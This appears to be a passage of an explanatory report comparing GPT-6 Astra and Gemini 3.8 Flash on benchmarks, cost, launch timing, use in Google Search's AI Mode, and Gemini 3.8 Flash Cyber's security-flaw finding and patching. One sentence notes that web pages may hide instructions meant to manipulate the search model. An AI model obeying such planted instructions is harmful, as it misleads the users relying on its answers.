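The DeepSWE gap is one or two attempts out of 452. Astra scored 68%, four points below Sol, when Artificial Analysis ran it on DeepSWE in Codex. There is no good evidence that Astra is better than Flash at making a clearly described change to an existing program.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Astra solved about 38 of the 66 tasks and Flash about 13. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra in one setup and 56% in another, so this result does not depend on OpenAI's own testing.

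Astra's lead of eight to ten points on FrontierCode is less certain. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, follow each project's conventions and produce code that maintainers could accept. OpenAI lists these instructions only for Astra, and they may account for some of the lead.

OpenAI's page has no Flash scores for computer use, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. Google reports a score of 59.0% for Flash on OSWorld-2.0, but this isn't directly comparable with Astra's 72.6% because the two companies did not measure quite the same thing. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Google's table and 70.2% in OpenAI's. An indirect comparison through Sol suggests that Astra leads Flash by about ten points, since Sol scores 3.6 points above Flash in Google's table and 6.9 below Astra in OpenAI's.

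The same problem affects GDP.pdf, where Google's score for Flash (35%) is higher than Artificial Analysis' score for Astra (31%). Sol beats Flash in Google's results but loses to Astra in Artificial Analysis' results, so Astra is probably stronger here too.

### Cost and speed per task

Artificial Analysis ran both models on the same version of its index later in September. The Astra figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*.

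| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, max | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 | 8.8 minutes |
| Astra, high | 51 | $1.73 | 12,000 | 4.0 minutes |
| Astra, medium | 50 | $1.54 | 10,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| Astra, low | 46 | $0.82 | 4,000 | 1.6 minutes |
| Flash, high | 41 | $1.24 | 71,000 | 3.8 minutes |
| Flash, medium | 40 | $0.93 | 53,000 | – |

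At low effort, Astra scores five points higher than Flash does at high effort, costs a third less and finishes in less than half the time. It also costs less than Flash at medium effort. Flash generates tokens about six times as fast, but Astra finishes sooner because it uses only about one eighteenth as many.

As with Sol, most of the difference in cost comes from input. Excluding output, Astra costs about $0.62 at low effort and Flash costs $0.97 at high effort, which suggests that Flash processes roughly 20 times as much input. Astra's savings are averages across the index, so customers may not see the same savings on their own tasks.

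Astra may do worse on some tasks because it takes fewer turns. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, it took 24 turns per task at maximum effort, compared with 45 for Sol, and its rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. Artificial Analysis reported these results together but did not show that taking fewer turns caused the lower rating.

Flash is probably cheaper than Astra for code changes. An average DeepSWE attempt cost $2.36 with Flash and $6.46 with Sol, according to Max (2026), in *昨晚，硅谷经历了AI诸神之战* ("Last night, Silicon Valley saw a battle of the AI gods"). There is no matching figure for Astra, but at maximum effort it cost about 15% more than Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index. The same ratio on DeepSWE would put Astra at about $7.40 per attempt, which is about three times what Flash costs now and one and a half times what Flash will cost from January. Astra might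 be cheaper at a lower effort level, but the effect on its score is unknown.

Cost per task favors Flash for well-defined programming and video, and Astra at low effort for mixed office and technical work, even though Flash is cheaper per token. Both are worth testing on a sample of real jobs, because the amount an agent reads varies so much from one job to another.

### Why did both companies stress coding and agents?

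Both companies described agents as a way to hand over whole jobs. Google wrote that 3.8 Flash has the "dependability required for critical enterprise autonomy", and illustrated this with the model's finance and legal results.

Brockman told reporters that "we've been bottlenecked" by the need for connectors, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. A connector is code that links an AI system to a company's software, and until now the system could usually work inside that software only after someone had written one. An insurer with a 20-year-old claims program, for example, may have no practical way to connect a model to it. An agent that can use the screen could open each claim and fill in the form without a connector.

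OpenAI also quoted business customers. The trading firm Jane Street said Astra's code needed less reworking before use, and the legal AI company Harvey praised how Astra handled unsupported assumptions. OpenAI chose these testimonials, so they are better evidence of which customers it wants than of how well the model performs.

Both companies also use AI to develop AI. Google used agent loops in its work on 3.8 Flash. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Better coding agents could speed up a company's own research, but neither company gave that as its reason for emphasising them.

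Commentators focused more on the market. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, said developers were competing for a share of users' budgets and wanted to show that they were innovating as fast as their rivals. His remarks appear in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，"模型疲劳"问题凸显* (2026) ("Tech giants update AI models in quick succession, and 'model fatigue' emerges"), which relays a CNBC report.

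Agents also bring in much more revenue per request than chat. A short question to Flash costs about half a cent, while an average task on the September index costs $1.24, over 200 times as much. This gives any company that sells tokens a strong reason to promote agents.

### Did the releases answer each other?

Four large American developers released models within three days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September, Google and Meta followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI released Astra on Thursday. 21世纪经济报道's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* ("GPT-6, Gemini and Muse iterate rapidly, and the large-model throne is no longer secure", 2026) described the week as a race in which one company overtook another within five hours.

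The dates make it very unlikely that OpenAI built or scheduled Astra as a reply to 3.8 Flash. On 1 August, OpenAI was already calling Astra "our next major model" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing some work on the model until it had stronger security controls. On 1 September, the day before Google's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the safeguards were good enough for release and that the model would be available "soon".

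That history also offers an explanation for OpenAI's slower pace, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to work on safeguards. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, so competition may still have influenced how quickly it launched once that work was done.

The launch date is consistent with Google's own release schedule. Google released 3.7 Flash 23 days after 3.6 Flash, and the same interval would have put 3.8 Flash on Saturday, 5 September, three days after its actual launch on Wednesday. Google had known about Astra for a month and could have moved a finished model forward by a day or two to avoid being overshadowed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

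With releases this frequent, some will coincide by chance. If Google releases a Flash model every three weeks, a rival's launch has about a one-in-seven chance of falling within a day of a Flash release. Four companies launching within three days is a much rarer coincidence, and a shared cause may have contributed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays.

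Meta's release is the best example of a public response, though only in its marketing. Meta says its new model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 75.4% on DeepSWE, 1.7 points above the score Google had just announced for Flash. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, shared the results and asked who Gemini was, as 刘 (2026) reported in *谷歌又发新模型，Meta AI负责人"挑衅"：Gemini是谁啊？* ("Google releases another model, and Meta's AI chief taunts: who's Gemini?"). The lead amounts to about two of the test's 113 tasks, too few to establish which model is better.

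Meta could not have trained a model in the hours after Google's launch. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang linked the update to Meta's plans for personal agents that work around the clock. The companies were competing for the same customers and watching each other's scores, but their models were already well into development.

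## How is it used in Google Search's AI Mode?

From the day Gemini 3.8 Flash was released, Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could choose it in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Free users stayed on the older Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems never to have become their default, because Google gave everyone the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November.

### What AI Mode is

Google Search offers AI-written answers in two places, in addition to its usual ranked list of web pages. An AI Overview is a short summary on the results page, which Google shows when it expects a summary to help. AI Mode is a separate tab where a model writes the whole reply, with links, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google recommends it for complicated questions that would otherwise take several searches, and by May 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's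 *A new era for AI Search*.

Since January 2026, users have been able to ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context intact, as Google's *Just ask anything* explains. The two features can still run on different models. Google's launch post for 3.8 Flash mentions AI Mode but not AI Overviews, so an AI Overview shown in September probably came from another model.

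### How it answers a question

*Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a light laptop with excellent battery life that can edit video without slowing down. With ordinary search results, that person might search for each requirement separately, open several reviews and compare them by hand.

AI Mode does much of this itself, using a method Google calls query fan-out. It breaks the question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once, according to Google's *AI in Search*. For the laptop, it might run one search for lightweight models, another for battery tests and a third for video-editing performance. The model then combines the results into one answer, perhaps with a comparison table, and links to the pages it used.

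Besides writing the answer, the model has to identify the question's three requirements, choose useful searches and detect when a page about battery life covers last year's version of the laptop. When Google brought Gemini 3 to Search in November 2025, it said the model's better reasoning let fan-out run more searches per question.

Coding ability is also useful in AI Mode, which can build interactive tools inside an answer. In May, Google announced plans to let subscribers in the United States create small apps there, such as a fitness tracker that uses live weather data. A model that writes better code should build these tools and apps more reliably. For the laptop question, 3.8 Flash's gains in software engineering would probably make little difference, but better multi-step reasoning could help.

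### Who could use 3.8 Flash, and where?

Subscribers had to select the model themselves. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026) quotes Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, telling subscribers to tap the plus icon and pick it from a menu. The menu also had an "Auto" setting, but Stein's announcement did not explain which models that setting used, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*. A subscriber who never opened the menu therefore couldn't know whether 3.8 Flash had written an answer.

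Free users had no menu. Their model was the default, which had been 3.5 Flash since May.

Google offered 3.8 Flash to subscribers worldwide, but perhaps only in English at first. Schwartz wrote in *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out in Google Search* that it was coming to English first, as 3.7 Flash had three weeks earlier. That precedent makes the report plausible, but Stein's announcement did not mention a language, and Google does not seem to have confirmed it.

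The same two subscriptions gave access to 3.8 Flash in the Gemini app and Google Sheets. According to Google, the more expensive one, Ultra, cost $99.99 or $199.99 a month in September, depending on how much usage the customer wanted. Consumers got 3.8 Flash sooner after its launch than they had 3.7 Flash. In August, Google announced 3.7 Flash for consumers only in Spark, a feature of the Gemini app, and added it to AI Mode a day later.

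### What changed after September

Schwartz expected Google to extend 3.8 Flash to free users within weeks or months. Google had done this with earlier models, first offering Gemini 3 Pro as an option and then making the faster Gemini 3 Flash the default a month later. This time, it skipped from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen:

| Date | New default for everyone | New option for subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | |
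| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | |
| 14 August | | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| 2 September | | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 13 October | | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 10 November | | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | |
| 3 December | | Gemini 4 Neon |

PPC Land's *ai mode* covers the history up to August. *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon* (Schwartz, 2026) reports the October addition.

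Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported that all Search users could use Hydrogen without a subscription, and that Google also began using it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Google extended the improvements to every language AI Mode supports. In Google Sheets, however, Hydrogen started with Pro and Ultra subscribers, as 3.8 Flash had.

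Google's publicity supports the view that free users went straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen. *Google выпустила Gemini 4 Hydrogen* ("Google has released Gemini 4 Hydrogen"), by Лазовский, says the picture Google used to show how Search answers had improved compares those two models.

3.8 Flash has probably left the AI Mode menu since then. Google's screenshot from 2 September did not show 3.7 Flash, just 19 days after it joined the menu. By 3 December, subscribers could choose Neon or Hydrogen, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026).

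### Why does Google use fast, cheap models for Search?

In February, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said Flash models run Search because they respond faster and cost less, Search Engine Journal reported. Google makes a Flash version of each new generation for this purpose through distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce much of what a larger one can do.

Suppose AI Mode reads 40,000 tokens of web pages to answer the laptop question and generates about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. At the prices Google charges developers, this would cost about 3.4 cents with 3.8 Flash and 18 cents with Gemini 4 Argon. If a billion people each asked one such question a month, the monthly total would be about $34 million with 3.8 Flash and $180 million with Argon.

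Google's own costs are not public and are probably lower than its prices, but the ratio would still matter to a company that answers most of these questions for free. It also helps explain why Google has limited Argon, Carbon and Neon to subscribers.

Speed matters because people are used to search results that appear almost at once. At 3.8 Flash's speed of about 300 tokens per second, people would hardly notice the delay from a few hundred tokens of reasoning, but they would notice the delay from several thousand.

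A quick answer to the laptop question might rely on one round of searches. If a battery figure comes from the manufacturer, a more thorough answer might take more rounds to find an independent test and then check whether it used the same screen and processor. The searches within a round run at the same time, but each new round has to wait for the results of the last. The table assumes one second per round and 300 tokens per second.

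| Part of the work | Quick answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 1 round, 1 second | 3 rounds, 3 seconds |
| Reasoning | 600 tokens, 2 seconds | 6,000 tokens, 20 seconds |
| Writing the answer | 450 tokens, 1.5 seconds | 450 tokens, 1.5 seconds |
| Total | 4.5 seconds | 24.5 seconds |

Someone about to spend $1,500 on a laptop might gladly wait another 20 seconds for a better answer, but someone checking a shop's opening hours would not. A slower model would make thorough answers impractical for almost everyone. At GLM-5.3-Flash's speed of 52 tokens per second, the thorough answer would take about two minutes.

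These times are illustrative. Google's launch post does not give response times for AI Mode or the model's effort level there, and real searches may take more or less than a second. Google DeepMind also warns that 3.8 Flash may sometimes be slow or time out.

Hydrogen reduces this problem. Google reports that Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash, and designed it to use fewer output tokens (Owen, 2026, *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*). If that ratio held for the laptop question, the thorough answer would take about 10 seconds.

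The extra waiting time could be one reason Google never made 3.8 Flash the default, but the release calendar is at least as good an explanation. Google had kept Gemini 3 Flash as the default for about five months and 3.5 Flash for almost six, so it may have preferred to wait for the next generation rather than change the model for a billion people every few weeks.

### How accurate are the answers?

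No public study appears to have measured how often AI Mode's answers are wrong with 3.8 Flash selected, or how often its links fail to support those answers.

Results from other studies of Google's AI answers are a poor guide to 3.8 Flash in AI Mode, because the model used depends on the date, the feature and the account. A researcher who tested AI Mode with a free account in September or October would almost certainly have measured 3.5 Flash. A test in spring would have measured Gemini 3 Flash, and a test of AI Overviews would have covered a different feature. Even with a paid account, a researcher who used the Auto setting could not be sure which model answered.

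Search Engine Journal gave similar advice to website owners, who track how often AI Mode cites their pages. If a site received more citations in September than in August, the owner could not tell whether changes to the site had helped or the new model tended to cite different sources. The publication recommended recording the model's name with every test.

The closest evidence on 3.8 Flash is Google's report that Hydrogen makes less than a fifth as many invented claims, according to Лазовский. This suggests that 3.8 Flash had considerable room for improvement, but it doesn't show how often the model invented things. The ratio could be the same whether 3.8 Flash made 10 such claims in 1,000 answers or 200. The comparison also comes from tests of the models, not of AI Mode. Google gave no accuracy figures for the Search upgrade, as Owen noted.

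A model's tendency to guess from memory, which AA-Omniscience measures, also may not predict how well it performs in Search. AI Mode gives the model current web pages, which should prevent many errors about recent products and prices.

Search creates other opportunities for error, though. A page may be wrong or out of date, or may hide instructions meant to manipulate the model. The model may also misread a good page. For example, if a review measured 14 hours of battery life and quoted the manufacturer's claim of 18, the model might give 18 hours as the test result. That answer would be wrong even though it linked to a reliable source. An answer can also be correct when the linked page doesn't contain the information. A useful study would therefore have to check the facts and the links separately.

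Fan-out can also hide gaps in the evidence. Owen points out that a human researcher would say if they had found little on one part of a question, whereas an AI answer can put a weakly supported claim next to well-supported ones without warning. For the laptop, AI Mode might find dozens of pages about weight and battery life but only one forum post about video editing, then present all three in a comparison table that makes them look equally certain.

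Readers can catch such mistakes by opening the links, but few seem to do so. In October, Search Engine Roundtable reported on a study that put the click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode at 0.9%. If that rate is typical, most readers would not notice when a link didn't support the answer. Opening the page behind the most important claim is worthwhile before an expensive purchase or an important decision, whichever model wrote the answer.

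## How well does Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber find and fix security flaws?

In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber reproduced known security flaws about as well as the best rival models in Google's comparison. On a difficult test of repairing flaws, it nearly tied the leading model at about a third of the cost, but failed more than half the tasks. Google's teams report good results on real code but give few details, and there is very little outside testing.

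### How CodeMender finds and fixes a flaw

A vulnerability is often a small coding mistake. Suppose a photo app reads a picture's stated size, sets aside that much memory and copies the picture in without checking that it fits. If the file is larger than stated, the excess overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that memory. This might crash the app or let an attacker take control of it. A patch is a change to the code that removes the mistake, in this case by checking the picture's real size before copying it.

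Google supplies 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, Google DeepMind's harness for finding and fixing security flaws. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes how a job proceeds.

CodeMender starts by scanning a project for suspicious code. In the photo app, the model might flag the copying step because it has no size check, but another part of the program may already reject oversized files. CodeMender therefore builds a test that should trigger the flaw, runs it in a sandbox (an environment isolated from real systems), and confirms the flaw if the app crashes.

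The model then writes a patch, and CodeMender tests it. A language model also checks whether the change would break existing features, such as opening large but legitimate photos. Finally, a developer reviews the patch and decides whether to accept it.

Verifying a flaw before fixing it can save a lot of work. If a scan flagged 200 possible flaws and only 30 were real, a team without this step would have to investigate 170 false alarms by hand.

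### Why Google uses a small model

A large program has far more possible paths than a model can examine in one pass. Popa and Flynn (2026) argue in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that many calls to a cheap model can cover more of those paths than one call to an expensive model. CodeMender calls the model repeatedly and combines the findings in one report.

Coverage matters more to defenders than to attackers. Google's Raluca Ada Popa said that an attacker needs only one serious flaw in millions of lines of code, while a defender has to remove them all (Plumb, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*).

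In July, Google tested the predecessor, 3.5 Flash Cyber, on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. With a fixed number of calls, it found 55 different confirmed problems, compared with 47 for 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. It found ten problems that both other models missed.

The specialised model found 17% more flaws than the general one, a useful but modest gain. Its larger lead over Opus 4.6 is less informative, because Anthropic had released stronger models by then. Google left newer rivals out of a related Chrome test because their safeguards made them refuse the task. Defenders can use such comparisons to choose the best available model for the job, but not to judge which company's models are most capable.

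### What CyberGym measures

Google's main evidence of how well the model finds flaws comes from CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. The test uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *CyberGym*, 2025). All are memory mistakes of the same general kind as the one in the photo app, mostly in programs written in C and C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer.

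In CyberGym's standard task, an agent receives a program's code from before a flaw was repaired and a description of the flaw, which usually includes its cause and approximate location. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. CyberGym runs that input on the old and repaired versions of the program, and the agent succeeds only if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

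Reproducing a known vulnerability is hard for people too. Wang and colleagues cite research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce one from a public report. In their own tests, GPT-5 had the highest score, 22.0%.

Google describes its CyberGym result as evidence of "autonomous vulnerability discovery". That is generous if Google used the standard task, which gives the agent a description of the flaw and so is closer to confirming a bug report than to finding an unknown flaw. CyberGym also has a harder setting without the description, but Google doesn't mention using it in its launch post.

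Neither setting requires a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a test that covers discovery, reproduction and repair, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. That test would match CodeMender's whole process much better, but Google gave no score on it at launch.

### The CyberGym scores

Zeeb transcribed these results from Google's chart:

| Model | Points behind the leader | CyberGym score |
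|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 0 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 0.6 | 85.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 8.7 | 77.5% |

If Google ran all 1,507 tasks, Flash Cyber's lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security model, is about nine tasks. The margin of error on 86.2% would be nearly two points either way, so the two are effectively tied. The leads over Mythos 5 and Sol are 36 and 39 tasks. Those are less likely to be due to chance, but a difference in how the companies ran the test could easily explain them.

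In July, Google took its rivals' CyberGym scores from those companies' own reports. If it did so again in September, the scores in the table reflect different harnesses as well as different models.

The flaws in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and records which ones cause crashes. Popa and Flynn list more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results among the resources that help Google train its security models. They don't say in their post whether Google removed the CyberGym flaws before training. If it didn't, the model may have been trained on some of the test's problems.

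Other companies' models could have learned from the same flaws, since the projects and their fixes are public. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer flaws and found no strong sign that this had helped earlier models. But the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, almost a year before 3.8 Flash's knowledge cutoff, so their comparison is of little help here.

### How five calls can raise a score

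For the July CyberGym test, Google let CodeMender call 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times before submitting a single report. Google labelled the result pass@1 because CodeMender gave one answer per task, although the model could have had five chances to find that answer.

Extra calls are especially useful on CyberGym because an agent can test each input on the old program and submit one that makes it crash.

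A model that always solves 70 of 100 tasks, solves another ten half the time and never solves the remaining 20 would average 75% with one call per task. With five calls per task, it would almost always solve each of the ten uncertain tasks at least once, raising its score to nearly 80%. That gain of almost five points, with no improvement in the model itself, is larger than the gap between first and fourth place in Google's chart.

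It is unclear how much the five calls helped 3.5 Flash Cyber, because the July post describes only the five-call setup and has no one-call score on the same tasks for comparison. It is also unclear whether the 77.5% in the September chart is that July result or a new run. Google doesn't give the number of calls for either model in its launch post.

The number of calls each model was allowed affects how much of the 8.7-point rise reflects improvement in 3.8 Flash Cyber. The rise understates the improvement if the older model had five calls and the newer one had only one. If the newer model had five and the older one had one, some of the rise came from the extra calls.

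### Google's test in 20 programming languages

Most companies also run software written in languages other than C and C++, and many flaws in that software don't involve memory. For example, a website might show one customer another customer's orders because the programmer forgot to check who was asking. Google therefore built an internal test in which models look for many kinds of vulnerability in complex programs written in 20 languages.

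The older 3.5 Flash Cyber solved 46.6% of the tasks, 3.7 Flash solved 58.9% and 3.8 Flash Cyber solved 71.0%. According to Google, the model has to discover these flaws, so the test is closer to real scanning than CyberGym's standard task.

Surprisingly, 3.7 Flash, a general model, beat the specialised 3.5 Flash Cyber by more than 12 points, even though the two models are less than a month apart. In July, 3.5 Flash Cyber had clearly beaten the general 3.6 Flash on a different internal test, which used hard-to-find flaws in programs such as Chrome and Safari. Google's first round of security tuning may have helped mainly with software of that kind, or the general Flash models may have improved very quickly in August.

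The comparison doesn't include the ordinary 3.8 Flash, which has the same core as the Cyber version. Its score would show how much the security tuning adds, since the 12-point gain over 3.7 Flash could come mostly from the newer core. This matters to a company that can buy 3.8 Flash but can't get into the Fairwind Program, Google's application-only scheme for its security models.

Outsiders can't check the result because the tasks are private. The launch post also gives no scores for other companies' models and no false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a model that reported every suspicious line would find many real flaws but be useless to a team that had to read all the reports.

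### CWE-Bench, a test of repairs

The best outside evidence on patching comes from CWE-Bench, a test that Collinear AI (2026) launched on the same day as the model. Collinear AI builds tests and training material for AI developers. CWE-Bench is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software weaknesses run by the non-profit MITRE. Its 100 tasks cover 54 types of weakness.

Collinear designed the tasks so that a model can't pass by remembering a published fix. One task involves a program that fails to cancel users' login credentials when it should. Three of four leading agents fixed the places described in public reports but missed one that Collinear had added. They got no credit because an attacker could still have exploited it.

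Google reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber fixed 47.2% of the flaws on the first attempt, compared with 47.8% for "a leading frontier model". According to Zeeb's reading of Google's chart, the other model cost roughly three times as much per attempt. Since the success rates are almost equal, the same ratio would apply to the cost per working patch.

The unnamed rival is probably Claude Fable 5, which led Collinear's first leaderboard with 47%. Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.1, a day before Google's launch, and the newer model scored much higher in results that Google DeepMind published later in the autumn:

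| Model | CWE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, September | 47.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 11 points below Fable 5.1 and 21 points below Astra, which was released a day after it. These gaps are large, though the setups may have changed between September and the later tests. Google's model was therefore close to the best on the original leaderboard, but probably not close to the best model built by that week. Its low cost was more distinctive than its score.

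### What does a 47% success rate mean for a security team?

If a team gave the model 100 confirmed flaws as hard as those in CWE-Bench, on average 47 of its patches would work, but the team wouldn't know in advance which ones.

The model could still save time. If a developer takes eight hours to write a patch and one hour to check one, fixing all 100 flaws by hand would take 800 hours. With the model, the team would spend 100 hours checking patches and 424 hours writing replacements for the 53 that failed. The total of 524 hours is about a third less. A failed patch may also be a useful draft if it repairs four of the five places it needs to fix.

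That calculation assumes the reviewers catch every bad patch. If they caught only 80%, about 11 failed patches would get through along with the 47 good ones, and nearly one in five of the flaws the team marked as fixed would still be open. An open flaw marked as fixed could be worse than a known one, because the team would stop looking for it.

Bad patches are easy to miss if the only check is to repeat the test that exposed the flaw and see whether the program still crashes. Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026) describes a study of the same name by Shen and colleagues, who found that relying on this check alone makes success rates look 1.83 times as high as they are, on average. At that ratio, a model that fixed 40 flaws out of 100 would appear to have fixed 73.

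In the photo app, for example, a patch that rejects every photo over a certain size would stop the crash, but customers could no longer open large pictures. Another patch might add the missing check to the main viewer but leave the same mistake in the code that makes thumbnails.

A project's ordinary tests may not help either, because programmers usually write them to check that features work. Endor Labs, a software security company, gives an example where reversing two lines of code brings a vulnerability back while every functional test still passes. It compares accepting AI patches because they pass such tests to flipping a coin. A careful team would write a test for the vulnerability, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and have someone who knows the code read the patch.

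The 47% figure is not a reliable guide to the model's success rate on everyday flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below Fable 5's 47% on CWE-Bench's first leaderboard, but it fixed 193 of 230 flaws (84%) on *PatchEval* (2025), another test of repairs to real vulnerabilities. The gap comes from differences in the tasks, grading and harness, and a team's own results with 3.8 Flash Cyber could vary just as widely.

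Some of PatchEval's original tests, like some in SWE-Bench Pro, rejected correct repairs that differed from the expected one. PatchEval's developers revised those tests in July.

### Reports from Google's own teams

At launch, Google published three results from real security work. All three testers belong to Google, including Wiz, a cloud security company it bought earlier in 2026. These teams know their own software well and can judge a patch better than most outsiders. But they also have an interest in the product's success, and Google chose which results to publish.

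The Chrome security team reported that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models, which Google describes as much larger. This is the most relevant of the three results for patching, because billions of people depend on Chrome's code. Google doesn't name the other models or say how many vulnerabilities the test included, and 13 correct patches to 5 would be much weaker evidence than 260 to 100.

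Refusals could also have affected the comparison. Newer rival models refused to do Google's Chrome test in July, and Google didn't explain in its launch post how the September test treated refusals. If refusals counted as failures, part of 3.8 Flash Cyber's advantage may come from its looser safeguards. Those would still help a defender who needs a patch, but they wouldn't show that the model is better at writing one.

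Wiz tested 3.8 Flash Cyber on an internal benchmark for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Google reports that the model's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities it found, was 7.5% to 9.7% higher than that of other leading models, at 2.3 to 5.2 times lower cost.

Zeeb reads the recall figures as percentage points, but Google's wording could also mean relative improvements. If a rival found 60% of the flaws, an improvement of 7.5 points would bring 3.8 Flash Cyber to 67.5%, while a relative improvement of 7.5% would bring it to 64.5%. The cost advantage is large on either reading. Google has not published the rivals' names, the number of flaws or the number of false alarms. The false alarm count matters because a model can raise its recall by reporting more suspected flaws.

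Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used the model to find a "critical foundational vulnerability" in less than two hours. Google says finding such a flaw usually takes months. It doesn't identify the affected software or disclose how many other searches found nothing. If 50 searches had failed first, the result would be less impressive, though the searches could still cost far less than months of expert work.

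The same team reported a similar success in July, when 3.5 Flash Cyber took two hours to find serious flaws in Google's public interfaces and a sensitive internal service. The September discovery is therefore good evidence that these models can find important flaws quickly, but not that the new model is faster.

In a video that Plumb describes, Chrome's engineering director, Doug Turner, said that 3.8 Flash Cyber found a vulnerability that had been in Chrome and Chromium, the open-source project behind it, for 13 years. Many people and automated tools had examined that code, so the discovery suggests that the model can find flaws they miss. Turner also said that vulnerability reports to Chrome had risen sharply "overnight" because of generative AI. A team receiving so many reports may benefit more from reliable patches than from more discoveries.

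TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) listed what Google had not published about 3.5 Flash Cyber: false-positive rates, the share of patches that developers accepted, how often patches broke something else, and independent tests on production systems. The September launch post leaves out the same information about 3.8 Flash Cyber. The acceptance rate would be especially useful, and Google probably has it because it already runs the model on its own code and has developers review the patches.

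### Results from outside Google since September

Collinear appears to be the only outside organisation to have published a test score for 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google was working with more than 650 partners worldwide at launch, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Some may be keeping good results private, since a company has little reason to announce how many security flaws it found in its own systems.

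Customers have publicly praised CodeMender. In July, for example, the head of security operations at the trading company Robinhood said it had found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools missed. The comment appeared in Google's announcement of a CodeMender preview that used the generally available Gemini models, so it is better evidence for the harness than for any Flash Cyber model.

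The most prominent flaws the model might have helped find are two critical ones in PHP, a language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency patches for them in October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. But Google had also released Gemini 4 Argon by then, so 3.8 Flash Cyber should not get the credit without confirmation that the researchers used it.

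Public leaderboards don't show how well 3.8 Flash Cyber performs either. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* lists results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and older Gemini models but not for 3.8 Flash Cyber. It has 246 challenges and a published method, so it is easier to check than the internal test Google cited at launch. Its scores use the best of three runs per challenge, so they aren't comparable with first-attempt results.

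Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests how well models find and patch security flaws. On 5 November, Meta's Wonder led with 80.4%, and Gemini 4 Argon was third with 77.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber was not among the top nine, perhaps because Vals AI had not tested it. Google's price advantage may not last, since MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at an average of five cents per test, compared with $5.11 for Argon. A defender choosing a model in December would need 3.8 Flash Cyber's results on such a test to know whether it is still good value.

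## Who may use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and why is access restricted?

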